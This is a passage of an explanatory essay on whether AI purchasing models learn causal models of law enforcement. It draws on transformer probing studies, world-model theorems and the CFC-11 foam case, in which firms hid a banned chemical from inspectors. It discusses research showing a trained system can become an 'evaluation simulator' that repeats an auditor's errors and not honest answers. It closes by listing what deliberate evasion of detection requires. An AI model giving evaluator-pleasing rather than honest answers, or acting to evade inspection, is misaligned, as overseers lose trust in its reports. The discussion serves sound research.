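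The trained network tended instead to group boards that have the same legal next moves. It distinguished different boards with the same legal moves at a rate of 0.458, and boards with different legal moves at 0.625. Its Othello training had rewarded it for predicting moves, which it could often do while ignoring other differences between boards.

Despite these scores, it may still have learned something useful about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to report which color had more pieces, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without Othello training. Across several network types, those that scored better on the inductive bias probe also tended to do better on such tasks.

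For the orbits, they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming each planet stays where it is. But when they trained copies of it on simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

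They then trained it to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, the network received 1% of the true forces and predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues also trained it on force magnitudes from a collection of 10,000 simulated systems, and used software that searches for formulas to find which law its predictions followed. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance at all.

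As a check, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar examples. The same software recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. The examples contained enough information, so the failure came from how the transformer generalized from them.

Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also made mostly poor force predictions in a smaller experiment. The prompt gave 10 true values for each solar system but did not identify them as forces. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training data, so the poor predictions are probably better evidence that the models failed to recognize where to apply the law than that they hadn't stored it.

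### Newton with a short memory

The failure seems to depend on details of the training. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that its map of space was inaccurate. The best linear probe could recover only about 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network no information about which bins were neighbors, so it had to learn this from data. A network that represents distances badly will have trouble computing a force that depends on them.

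Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors now built up until the predicted planet flew off or fell into the sun, but adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this. The networks then predicted well but still did not represent force precisely when they could see many past positions.

Changing the context length, the number of past positions the network can use, made the decisive difference. Newton's laws require only two, because the current and previous positions determine the next one if the time step is short. With a context of 2, a linear probe recovered 99.9% of the variation in the force, but only about 90% of the variation in the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse. With a context of 100, it recovered about 90% for the force and 99.8% for the ellipse. The network apparently fitted a curve to the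 orbit when it was given a long stretch of positions, and computed something close to the force when it was given only two.

The curve-fitting networks also made more accurate predictions far into the future, because noise in any one position affected them less. Selecting networks by accuracy alone would therefore have favored Kepler's approach over Newton's.

The two papers test slightly different things. Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which show that a network's activations contain the force but not that the network would use it on a new task. The sun's pull was also the same function of the planet's position in all their orbits, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the masses. The short-context transformer might still do badly on the inductive bias probe. But Liu and colleagues do show that a transformer can learn to represent the force when its inputs make curve fitting difficult.

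A purchasing model that receives ten years of monthly quotes from each supplier can forecast the next quote by extending the price trend, so training it to forecast does little to make it represent what causes prices to change. Cutting the history to two months would prevent this, but two quotes are not enough to infer how strictly the law is enforced at a plant, in the way that two positions determine the rest of an orbit. The firm would have to replace the long price history with enforcement records, such as inspections and fines.

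### Teaching a purchasing model to predict seizures

The firm can adapt the inductive bias probe to its own model. It trains a copy of the model to predict whether customs officers will seize a shipment, using a few examples in which every cheap plant is uninspected and loses its shipment, and every expensive plant is inspected and gets its shipment through. The testers then have the copy make predictions for cheap inspected plants and expensive uninspected ones. The examples can be grouped by either price or enforcement, so these predictions show which grouping the model tends to use.

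There are now four kinds of plant. The table shows what share of pairs of different kinds would meet each measure, without rescaling.

| How the model groups plants | Same enforcement, same prediction | Different enforcement, different prediction |
|---|---|---|
| By enforcement | 100% | 100% |
| By price | 0% | 50% |
| Not at all (one answer for all) | 100% | 0% |

The model that groups by price still gets half of the second column right because some of the pairs there also differ in price.

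A language model may have read that customs officers often seize goods from uninspected factories, and could answer from that alone. The testers can therefore reverse the outcomes in half of the rounds, so that inspected factories lose their shipments. The reversed outcomes are unrealistic, but a model that readily groups factories by enforcement should still learn to use enforcement to tell them apart.

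As in the choice tests, the descriptions need several signs of enforcement. The examples could give how often inspectors visit, while the descriptions of the test plants list only fines and citations. A model that treats visits and fines as signs of the same thing should apply the grouping it learned from the examples to the test plants.

The number of examples affects the result. When Vafa and colleagues increased the examples per dataset from 10 to 500, the Othello transformer's score for distinguishing boards rose from 0.363 to 0.853, while its score for respecting them fell from 0.862 to 0.578. The firm should therefore report results for several dataset sizes and compare them with an untrained copy's results. If the purchasing model groups by enforcement after 10 examples and an untrained copy needs 500, the purchasing model's earlier training probably helped. If both need 500, they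 probably learned the grouping from the examples.

### A city from its distances

A firm can't safely assume that a language model knows nothing about enforcement just because nobody included facts about it in the training data. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) shows that such models can infer facts that no training document states. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but no document said so, and all of the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers away. When asked afterwards which city the name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average across five such places, without seeing any distances in the prompt or writing out any reasoning.

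The models could also apply what they had inferred. Asked to pick the typical food of one of these places from a list that included foods of neighboring countries, they assigned an average probability of 57% to the correct one. In another task, each training document recorded a single coin flip. Models that had seen a coin land heads 80% of the time gave 80% a higher probability than did models that had seen one land heads 70% of the time, and Treutlein and colleagues could tell the two groups apart in 22 of 24 cases. Distinguishing those coins with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined information from many documents.

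GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on each of the four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. But the results varied a lot, and both models struggled with complicated patterns. In the hardest case, the training data came from two unnamed mathematical functions, and GPT-3.5 identified the pair only somewhat more often than chance. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of that time were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about what current ones can do.

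Enforcement could be harder to infer than the identity of a city. A few hundred distances fit only one point on the map, but cheap power from a local dam could explain a thousand low quotes from one province as well as a lack of inspectors could. If the data also include delays, seizures and fines, far fewer explanations fit. A language model has an advantage because its training text already covers labor inspection, so it only has to link that concept to the province, much as GPT-3.5 already had the concept of Paris.

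Later work extends the result to models' own behavior. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which language models trained to choose risky options could then report that they were risky, at least in some circumstances. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarizes another experiment by the same group, in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave more generally as if it were living in the 19th century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models absorb more from sources whose claims agree with other training data. A purchasing model might similarly learn to discount an auditor's certificates when shipments from the plants that auditor approved keep being seized, even if no document calls the auditor unreliable.

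### Asking the system

If a model can report its risk preferences, the firm might ask whether it knows which plants are uninspected. The answer would be useful evidence, but a language model can correctly report that a province has no inspectors even if that fact did not affect its orders.

It is also hard to train a system to answer reliably. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove two theorems about systems that learn from feedback on their answers. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world. If a referee makes a wrong call because he trusts a mistaken linesman, his call is honest but not truthful. Trainers usually can't see a system's beliefs, so they reward answers they judge to be true and hope to get honest ones.

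Suppose the firm trains its purchasing model to answer the question "Does this plant run its ventilation?" An auditor visits each plant in the training data and marks the model's answers right or wrong. If the auditor is always right, the model could earn full marks either by giving its own best estimate or by predicting what the auditor will conclude. Friedl and colleagues call a system that predicts the auditor's conclusion an evaluation simulator. The two policies differ when a plant prepares for the visit, as the worker at True Metals described. An honest model that has learned about such preparations would answer that the ventilation is usually off, while an evaluation simulator would answer that it is on.

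A system is "robustly capable" if it behaves optimally after any change in conditions. According to one theorem, if evaluators make mistakes during training in a pattern that the system can learn, every robustly capable system will be an evaluation simulator, because predicting the mistakes earns more reward than honesty does. So if staged visits regularly fool the auditor during training, a capable system will learn from the auditor's feedback to repeat the auditor's errors.

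The impossibility theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions. If the training method is indifferent between all systems that are robustly capable under the training conditions, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. Both kinds of system get the maximum reward in training, so feedback on their answers gives such a method no basis for choosing between them.

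The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods have inductive biases, as the Othello and orbit experiments show, and these might favor honest answers or simulated ones. The theorem gives no probability for either. It also covers only methods that depend on behavior, so it doesn't rule out training that uses probes or edits to activations, which Friedl and colleagues suggest researching.

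Other assumptions make the setting easier than real life. The system and its trainers share the same variables, and every question is about the value of one of them. A purchasing model might have no variable for "ventilation", only a score that mixes paperwork, price and plant size. Friedl and colleagues note that it is then unclear what an honest answer would be. The theorem about mistaken evaluators also requires that the system's answers affect nothing except its reward, which would be false if the firm used those answers to place orders.

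The firm can narrow the gap by sending investigators to some plants without notice and including those cases in the training data. Training would then penalize a model that predicted only the results of announced audits. But a model could still learn to predict what the investigators find, and its answers would be wrong wherever an owner fools the investigators too.

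## What happens to each system when enforcement changes

A firm that has tested its purchasing program still has to predict what the program will do when a government changes how it enforces the law. Economists faced the same problem when they tried to use records of past behavior to choose new policies.

### A speed test on a flat road

In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo explained why a relation can fit the past closely and then fail. Suppose someone tests a car on a flat, dry road and records its top speed for each position of the gas pedal. The record may be good enough to drive by, but it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it can become wrong as soon as part of the car changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little autonomy, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. A relation has more autonomy if it would still hold under a wider range of changes. The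 laws of friction have a lot of autonomy because they hold no matter what happens to the rest of the car.

The proxy learner's link between origin and price has little autonomy because it depends on a chain of other relations, from the number of inspectors to what owners spend on compliance and the prices they quote. If any of these changes, origin can stop predicting price.

The proxy learner can still rely on the neglected province's name for thirty years if no government changes enforcement there in that time. Haavelmo distinguished autonomy, which concerns the changes that could happen, from persistence, which depends on the changes that do happen. A long record of good predictions is therefore evidence that conditions were stable, but only weak evidence that the program could still predict well if they changed.

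Records can also fail to show an important cause. Haavelmo distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is how much a change in it would alter the result, from its influence in a particular set of data. If customs officers seized 2% of shipments from every province throughout the firm's records, the seizure rate explains none of the differences between provinces. A learner that discards variables with no explanatory value in those records would discard the seizure rate, although a change in it could cost the firm a lot.

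Sometimes the records are even misleading about the direction of an effect. Haavelmo described a simple economy in which prices rise when banks lend more than people save, and a high interest rate prevents this. Suppose that banks respond to excess lending by raising the interest rate. While they do so, prices and the interest rate rise together. Someone who learned only from the records would expect a higher rate to raise prices, although in this economy it would hold them down.

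Robert Lucas made a related argument about government policy in 1976. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the behavior that the old statistics describe. Lucas concluded that success in short-term forecasting doesn't show that a model can predict the effects of a different policy. Similarly, a purchasing program might forecast next month's quotes almost perfectly but be useless when enforcement tightens.

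Jacob Marschak advised in 1953 finding out only as much about the structure as the decision requires, so the firm doesn't necessarily need a complete model of the market, with every inspector and every owner's expectations. Many decisions depend on a combination of mechanisms that is much easier to estimate than each mechanism separately. What the solvent buyer needs to know therefore depends on the kind of crackdown.

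### One shipment in ten

Suppose a lax supplier, which no inspector visits, charges 90 for a shipment of solvent, and a strict supplier charges 100. Customs officers sometimes seize the lax supplier's goods, and the firm then has to buy the shipment again from the strict supplier, whose goods they never seize. If p is the chance of a seizure, then

expected cost of the lax choice = 90 + 100p.

At a seizure chance of 2%, the lax choice costs 92 on average. At 10% it costs 100, the same as the strict choice, and at 20% it costs 110.

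In one kind of crackdown, the labor ministry sends inspectors to the lax plant. The owner installs ventilation and raises the quote to 104. A price reader and an enforcement modeler both switch to the strict supplier with their next order. Understanding the crackdown doesn't save the firm any money here, because the new quote is enough to make the decision.

The proxy learner may take longer to switch. Suppose it picks a supplier before asking for quotes, by comparing the average of each supplier's last twelve prices. After eight orders at 104, the lax supplier's average is still 99.3. The learner switches after the ninth order, having overpaid by 4 on each, or 36 in total.

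In another kind of crackdown, customs officers start opening more crates, and the chance of seizure rises from 2% to 20%. The lax supplier still quotes 90. An enforcement modeler that knows the new figure switches suppliers at once. A price reader keeps buying at 90, and each shipment costs the firm an average of 110 for as long as the crackdown lasts.

How a proxy learner responds depends on the firm's bookkeeping. If the accountants record each replacement as an ordinary order from the strict supplier, the lax supplier's average cost stays at 90 and the seizures don't affect the program's choice. If they charge replacements to the lax supplier, one seizure in the last twelve orders raises its average to 98.3 and two raise it to 106.7. If each lax shipment has a 20% chance of being seized, the second seizure comes with the tenth order on average. Once the program switches to the strict supplier,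 it stops collecting data on lax shipments. If customs officers went back to their old habits the next year, the program would have no data showing the change, whereas an enforcement modeler that receives published seizure figures could switch back.

Now suppose customs announces the same crackdown six months ahead, and the firm must sign a contract for twelve monthly shipments. The lax supplier would cost 92 a month for six months and 110 for the next six, or 1,212 in total, compared with 1,200 for the strict supplier. As in the crackdown test, an enforcement modeler signs with the strict supplier, while a price reader and a proxy learner sign with the lax one. If the crackdown started a month later, the lax contract would cost 1,194, and all three would be right to choose it.

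Lucas's point also applies to the announcement. Other buyers read it, and if many of them turn to the strict supplier, it may raise its quote to 108. Replacements would then cost 108 as well, and the seizure chance at which the two suppliers cost the same would rise from 10% to 16.7%. An enforcement modeler that ignored other buyers would then predict the seizures correctly but still use the 10% threshold.

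Marschak's advice shows that some of these decisions take little knowledge. When inspectors raise the price where enforcement is weak, the buyer needs only today's quotes. When customs officers seize more goods, it also needs to know whether the chance of seizure is above or below 10%, but not whether it is 20% or 60%, or why the officers changed their practice. A program could handle that crackdown well with a single number for the seizure chance and no information about inspectors, fines or permits, so good orders during one crackdown are weak evidence that a buyer has a rich model of institutions.

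### When nobody announces the change

Customs may also start opening more crates without telling anyone. Suppose an enforcement modeler assigns a 10% probability to such a crackdown. Its expected seizure chance is then 3.8%, so it stays with the lax supplier. A seizure is ten times as likely during a crackdown, so if officers seize the next shipment, the probability of a crackdown rises to about 53% and the expected seizure chance to 11.5%. The modeler switches after this one seizure, whereas the proxy learner needed two. This depends on the modeler's initial estimate, because if it had started from 5%, it would have stayed with the lax supplier after the first seizure.

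Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, develop a general method for this situation. The agent assigns probabilities to the current state of the environment and to which part of it has changed, and updates them together after each observation. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that when changes are described as interventions in a causal model, the problem keeps the mathematical form that standard planning algorithms rely on, despite the uncertainty about the change, which could have made planning much harder.

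Even with perfect data, the agent may be unable to tell what changed. In the paper's example, a fair coin has been altered and now lands heads 75% of the time. The alteration could have turned half of the tails into heads, or it could have turned all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails, with the same results. Similarly, a rise in seizures could come from stricter customs officers or from one plant that has started to label its drums badly. If the officers changed, the other lax plants on that route are riskier too, but if only the plant changed, the firm can buy from the lax plant next door. A program that tracks only the seizure chance for one supplier can't represent the difference between these two cases.

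### What coping with many changes implies

A program can handle one crackdown with very little knowledge, but it needs much more to handle every possible change. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem about agents that are told what has changed but can't retrain. If such an agent's regret, the gap between its expected result and the best possible one, stays low across a large enough set of changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its results.

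Richens and Everitt call these changes local interventions. Each one sets a variable to a fixed value or alters it by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as adding 5 to every quote. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with random mixtures of interventions, such as a 30% chance of one and a 70% chance of another.

An online *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives the intuition. To get good results despite disturbances, an agent has to account for how the immediate causes of its result work. Disturbances can also affect the causes of those causes, so the agent has to account for those too, and so on up the chain.

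The proof turns this into a procedure for reading a model off the agent's decisions. In the solvent example, suppose a tester wants to know what seizure chance the program's decisions imply, and can't look inside the program. The tester tells it that customs will follow its usual practice except in a random fraction r of cases, where officers will seize the shipment regardless. Increasing r from zero makes the lax supplier worse, and at some point the program switches. If it is optimal, it switches when the total seizure chance reaches 10%:

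s + r(1 − s) = 0.10,

where s is the usual seizure chance. A program that switches at r = 8.2% implies that s is 2%. One that switches at r = 5.3% implies that s is 5%.

The tester can repeat the procedure after changing something else. Suppose visits by labor inspectors make the lax plant's goods safer and so reduce seizures, while paperwork has no effect on seizures. An optimal program's switching point will then move when the tester announces a visit, but it shouldn't move when the tester announces that a clerk has filled in the missing forms. From enough of these switching points, the tester can work out which variables cause which and how strongly, including variables that the program never observes directly.

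A less than optimal program yields a less accurate model. Suppose the program's expected cost can exceed the minimum by as much as 1 per shipment. It might then switch at any total seizure chance from 9% to 11%, and the tester's estimate of a true 2% could fall anywhere between 0.9% and 3.1%. Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, the worst-case error grows in proportion to it, and that weak causal links may be missing from the reconstructed model. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to choose well after any such change.

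The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to learn how symptoms now relate to diseases, and has to work it out from how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms. By the theorem, medical software that did as well as the doctor across many such changes would have to contain equally good information about those causes.

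A firm can tell from its old orders that low prices and weak enforcement go together, but not which causes which unless it makes further assumptions. The theorem implies that if the orders used to train a program don't determine the causal model, no training method can guarantee low regret across all these changes, however many old orders the firm supplies.

### Why the price reader escapes

The theorem assumes that some changes in the environment alter which policy is best. No change does this for a program that has access to every current quote and whose only goal is to minimize the price it pays. Its best policy is to take the lowest quote before, during and after a crackdown, even if enforcement changes the quotes. The program therefore needs no causal model to be perfectly robust by its own measure.

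This applies Richens and Everitt's theorem to purchasing programs, which they don't discuss. But *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) states the general principle that if changes in the environment never affect the optimal policy, an agent that is optimal in one environment is optimal in all of them, even if it hasn't learned how any of them works.

The firm's measure includes the cost of replacing seized goods, so the best policy depends on enforcement and the assumption holds. But when customs officers seize 20% of lax shipments, the price reader's regret by this measure is 10 per shipment, which is too high for it to be the kind of robust agent that the theorem describes. The theorem doesn't imply, on either measure, that the price reader contains a model of enforcement.

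The escape also depends on the program seeing every quote. Richens and Everitt include the loss of an input among the changes that an agent must handle. If the lax supplier's quote doesn't arrive, the program has to estimate it, and the best estimate depends on market conditions. The program also has to estimate future prices, which depend on market conditions too, if a contract ties the firm to what a supplier will charge later. If the program did well in these cases after every change in enforcement, it would be much harder to describe as only reading prices.

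Richens and Everitt argue that an older result, the "good regulator" theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows only that some optimal controller's action is a fixed function of the system's state, and that the function can be trivial. People often cite the theorem as proof of a stronger claim, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. "Take the lowest quote" is a fixed function of the quotes. If such a function counts as a model, the price reader has a model of the market, but having one doesn't show whether a program can predict a seizure.

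### Goals with many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals instead. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as receiving a cheap shipment, then an inspected one, then two more cheap ones. The goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

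From such an agent's choices, Richens and colleagues can estimate the probability P that a particular action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The estimate of the seizure chance comes from offering the agent pairs of incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. For example, an agent might have to commit in advance either to a plan that succeeds if officers seize at most five of the next hundred lax shipments, or to one that succeeds if they seize more. Its choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely. Repeating the choice with numbers other than five narrows the estimate.

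For a seizure chance of 10% and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.15 at depth 10 and 0.045 at depth 100. The table gives the range that must contain the recovered estimate for this and two other seizure chances, at the same failure rate.

| True seizure chance | Recovered estimate, goals of depth 10 | Recovered estimate, goals of depth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% to 9.0% | 0% to 4.1% |
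| 10% | 0% to 24.9% | 5.5% to 14.5% |
| 20% | 0.1% to 39.9% | 14.0% to 26.0% |

At depth 10, the theorem guarantees almost nothing useful to the solvent buyer. Even if officers seize one shipment in ten, the recovered model could leave out seizures entirely. At depth 100, the estimates for 2% and 20% fall on the correct sides of the 10% threshold, so a buyer using the model would pick the cheaper supplier in both cases. Estimating a 10% chance to within one percentage point would take goals of depth about 2,000. For rare events, the error can be several times the probability, and Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not learn such events. Even a seizure that would ruin the firm could be one of them if it happens once in a thousand shipments.

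These are worst-case bounds, and actual agents may do better. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula gave no guarantee about any of them. The models recovered from these agents still had a low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals concern only the immediate result of its next action, we can't infer anything about the transition probabilities from its choices, even if the agent is optimal. Their proof constructs an agent that is optimal whatever those probabilities are. A program that places each order to get today's lowest price is close to this case. It may still contain a model of the market, as a language model doing the job probably would, but it doesn't need one to succeed.

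This is consistent with the 2024 theorem, which also covers agents that make a single decision. The theorem requires an agent to decide well after each of many changes in its environment, whereas the one-step agent's environment never changes.

Richens and colleagues also conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one. Suppose enforcement and prices always change in the same month. An agent that knows which combinations of enforcement and prices are likely to follow which can plan purchases for years without knowing whether enforcement affects prices or the reverse. It needs to know which affects the other only when someone intervenes, for example when a ministry sends inspectors or subsidizes a plant. A program that is excellent at planning long sequences of purchases in a stable market may therefore be unprepared for its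 first crackdown.

The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent observes the complete state of its environment, which seriously limits its application to the solvent market, where buyers can't see enforcement directly. Richens and colleagues write that it is unclear what an equally flexible agent would have to learn about hidden variables. The 2024 theorem allows hidden variables, but only if the agent copes with changes to them.

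### When orders affect enforcement

A large buyer can change the enforcement it faces. Suppose the firm needs twelve shipments a month, and each one it orders from the lax supplier makes customs officers more suspicious of the rest. If it orders m lax shipments in a month, the chance that officers seize any given one is m%. The firm's expected monthly cost is then

1,200 − 10m + m².

A program that ignored how its own orders affect the chance of seizure would keep adding lax shipments until that chance reached 10%. It would then order ten a month at an expected cost of 1,200 and save nothing. A program that accounted for this effect would stop at five, with an expected cost of 1,175.

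The 2024 theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the agent's decision has no effect on the parts of the environment that determine its result. Richens and Everitt made this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs, and expected that later work could remove it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment, and to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the environment. It also identifies conditions under which one robust agent's choices are enough to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment. A customs authority could in principle learn from such a buyer's orders how to respond to it.

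The shorter paper on causal discovery sets out an algorithm that works backward from the agent's result to its causes. The algorithm requires optimal decisions, and Ceriscioli and Mohan left decisions that are good but not optimal to future work. It also doesn't recover how a decision changes the variables it directly affects. In the example above, it would miss how the firm's orders change the chance of seizure, which is what a large buyer most needs to know.

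### What a recovered model proves about the program

Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem shows that an agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. For example, a buyer could be a huge table that lists the best order for every possible crackdown. A tester could calculate the seizure chance from the points where the best order changes, just as with any other optimal buyer. But the table doesn't list which plant's goods customs officers are likely to seize, so the tester would have to calculate that.

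The table therefore fails the working standard for knowing about enforcement, which requires a system to use the information to answer some question other than which supplier is cheaper. A table covering every combination of changes would be far too large to build. A real program that handled most of them would probably contain something more compact and easier to reuse. That seems a reasonable guess about how engineers build software and how networks learn, but neither theorem proves it.

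No purchasing program is likely to cope with every possible change either. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, but less. This fits Marschak's advice. A program that handles only customs crackdowns has to take account of what leads to seizures, but may have no information about permits or labor inspectors.

Both theorems also leave out learning after enforcement changes. A proxy learner can adapt to a crackdown by collecting new orders, and the cost depends on how quickly it learns. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh et al., 2020) compares models that have the direction of causation right with models that have it backward. When an intervention changes the cause, the correct model adapts much faster. Adding inspectors is such an intervention, because enforcement is the cause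 here and price is the effect. The proxy learner needed about ten orders. A firm that orders every day might place those in two weeks, so a causal model would give it only a small advantage, but a firm that orders twice a year would need five years.

An enforcement modeler can also fail, because the relations in its model may change too. Some economists doubt that any economic relation is unaffected by policy, and Haavelmo accepted that a relation that looks basic may depend on a more basic one. If the government starts to pay for ventilation in every plant it inspects, for example, stricter inspection no longer raises the quotes. A program that learned the old relation will still predict higher quotes and turn away from the lax plant just as the inspectors make it a safe place to buy.

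## What deliberate evasion requires beyond buying cheaply

When customs officers start seizing more goods, a buyer can switch to a supplier that obeys the law, or stay with the lax supplier and make the shipments harder to catch. The second response is deliberate evasion, an action chosen because it lowers the chance or the cost of being caught breaking a rule. The Chinese foam industry is a well-documented case in which some firms worked to hide a banned chemical, while others seem to have bought it only because it was cheap.

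### The cheaper foam agent

Makers of polyurethane foam need a blowing agent, a chemical that makes the foam expand. CFC-11 works well but destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, and the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required countries to stop producing it by 2010. In May 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012. A month later, The New York Times' *In a High-Stakes Environmental Whodunit, Many Clues Point to China* traced some of it to Xingfu, a town in Shandong province with about 1,700 businesses that make cooking and refrigeration equipment.

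Zhang Wenbo, who owned a refrigerator factory there, said he had a choice between a cheap agent and an expensive one that did less harm, and "of course" chose the cheap one. Officials had told him only the year before that the cheap agent damaged the atmosphere. "Nobody came to check what we were using, so we thought it was OK," he said. During the interview, four officials walked in, handed him a leaflet and ordered his factory closed.

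An owner in that position has reason to play down what he knew. But he could have made the purchase by comparing two prices, without knowing anything about enforcement. Someone who knew only the prices could not have made the remark about checks, because Zhang took the absence of inspectors as a sign that the agent was allowed.

Other firms knew it was not. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a nongovernmental organization, contacted 25 Chinese companies that made foam or its ingredients. Of the 21 that responded, 18 said they used CFC-11. According to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”*, which summarizes the EIA's report, a representative of one company said the legal agent, HCFC-141b, cost 1,000 yuan (about $150) a ton more. Several companies admitted CFC-11 was illegal and said they used it because it was cheaper and made better foam.

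Some companies also hid the CFC-11. One factory kept a stock of the legal blowing agent "just for show" when inspectors came. A company representative said that foam ingredients containing CFC-11 could be exported under the label "141b". Another said that contacts in the local environmental office phoned ahead of inspections so the factory could shut and the workers could hide. The plants that produced CFC-11 moved often to avoid inspectors. PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018) also describes a company that put up a sign calling itself a "farming plant", and an exporter that boxed its barrels in lumber boards and smeared the boxes with putty so customs officers would not bother to open them.

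Most of these details come from conversations with company representatives, and a salesman may exaggerate how easily he gets banned goods past customs. Laboratory tests later found CFC-11 in foam from three of the companies, which confirms that they used it but not how they hid it.

The penalties were small compared with the savings. Cooling Post reports fines of 5,000 to 1 million yuan, plus confiscation. At a saving of 1,000 yuan a ton, a factory that used 100 tons a year would save 100,000 yuan, so the highest fine would outweigh the saving only if the factory had more than a 10% chance of paying it each year. This leaves out confiscation and closure, which could cost much more. The New York Times reports that many polluters treated fines and shutdowns as a price of doing business.

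Other environmental rules made the temptation stronger. The government was reducing the supply of HCFC-141b, which also harms the ozone layer, and its price surged. The government also wanted better insulation in buildings, which increased the demand for foam.

### What the inspectors and the air samples found

The Chinese authorities disputed the scale of the problem. Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019) reports that the government counted 14 cases of illegal production between 2010 and mid-2018. In August 2018, inspectors searched 1,172 enterprises and found CFC-11 at 10 of them, less than 1%, compared with 18 of the 21 companies that answered the EIA. Neither group was a random sample. The inspectors also arrived a month after the EIA published its report, and some factories apparently received warnings by phone as well.

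Concealment doesn't keep emissions out of air samples taken far away. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimates that global emissions averaged 56,000 metric tons a year from 2008 to 2012 and 69,000 from 2014 to 2018. If everyone had obeyed the ban, old foam and chillers would still have leaked CFC-11, but total emissions should have been falling. An earlier study that Caixin describes put the increase from eastern China at about 7,000 tons a year, give or take 3,000.

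Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, objected that the foam market was too small to explain the emissions. If only a tenth of the CFC-11 escaped, emissions of 7,000 tons would mean that factories used 70,000 tons, more than China's production quota for the legal agent. But the share that escapes is uncertain. Montzka and colleagues cite industry estimates that 17% to 50% escapes while factories blow the foam, which would put the amount used at 14,000 to 41,000 tons.

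Global emissions then fell by 18,000 tons (26%) between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tons. Measurements in East Asia suggest that eastern China accounts for about 60% (plus or minus 30 percentage points) of the decline since 2014–2017. Montzka and colleagues think stricter enforcement after 2017 probably caused the decline, and they rule out the pandemic because emissions fell before it began.

The timing supports them, but several things changed at once. The government had also restricted sales of a chemical used to make CFC-11, and the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China Takes Action on Illegal CFC-11 Production and Use Following EIA Report* describes how the Chinese plastics industry association called for a voluntary boycott. The totals also don't show whether the fall came from owners like Zhang who switched agents or from firms that had been hiding their use and gave it up.

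### What hiding takes

Zhang's purchase would have made sense in a world without inspectors. A stock of legal agent that nobody uses makes sense only if an inspector might come. To choose such a thing for that reason, a system needs four things that cheap buying doesn't require:

- A representation of detection. Something inside the system has to stand for the chance that someone notices the breach, separately from the price.
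- Actions that affect detection. The foam makers could relabel drums, move a plant or keep stock for show.
- A horizon longer than one purchase. The stock costs money today and pays off at the next inspection.
- An objective that counts penalties. A system that loses nothing when officers seize a shipment has no reason to pay to prevent it.

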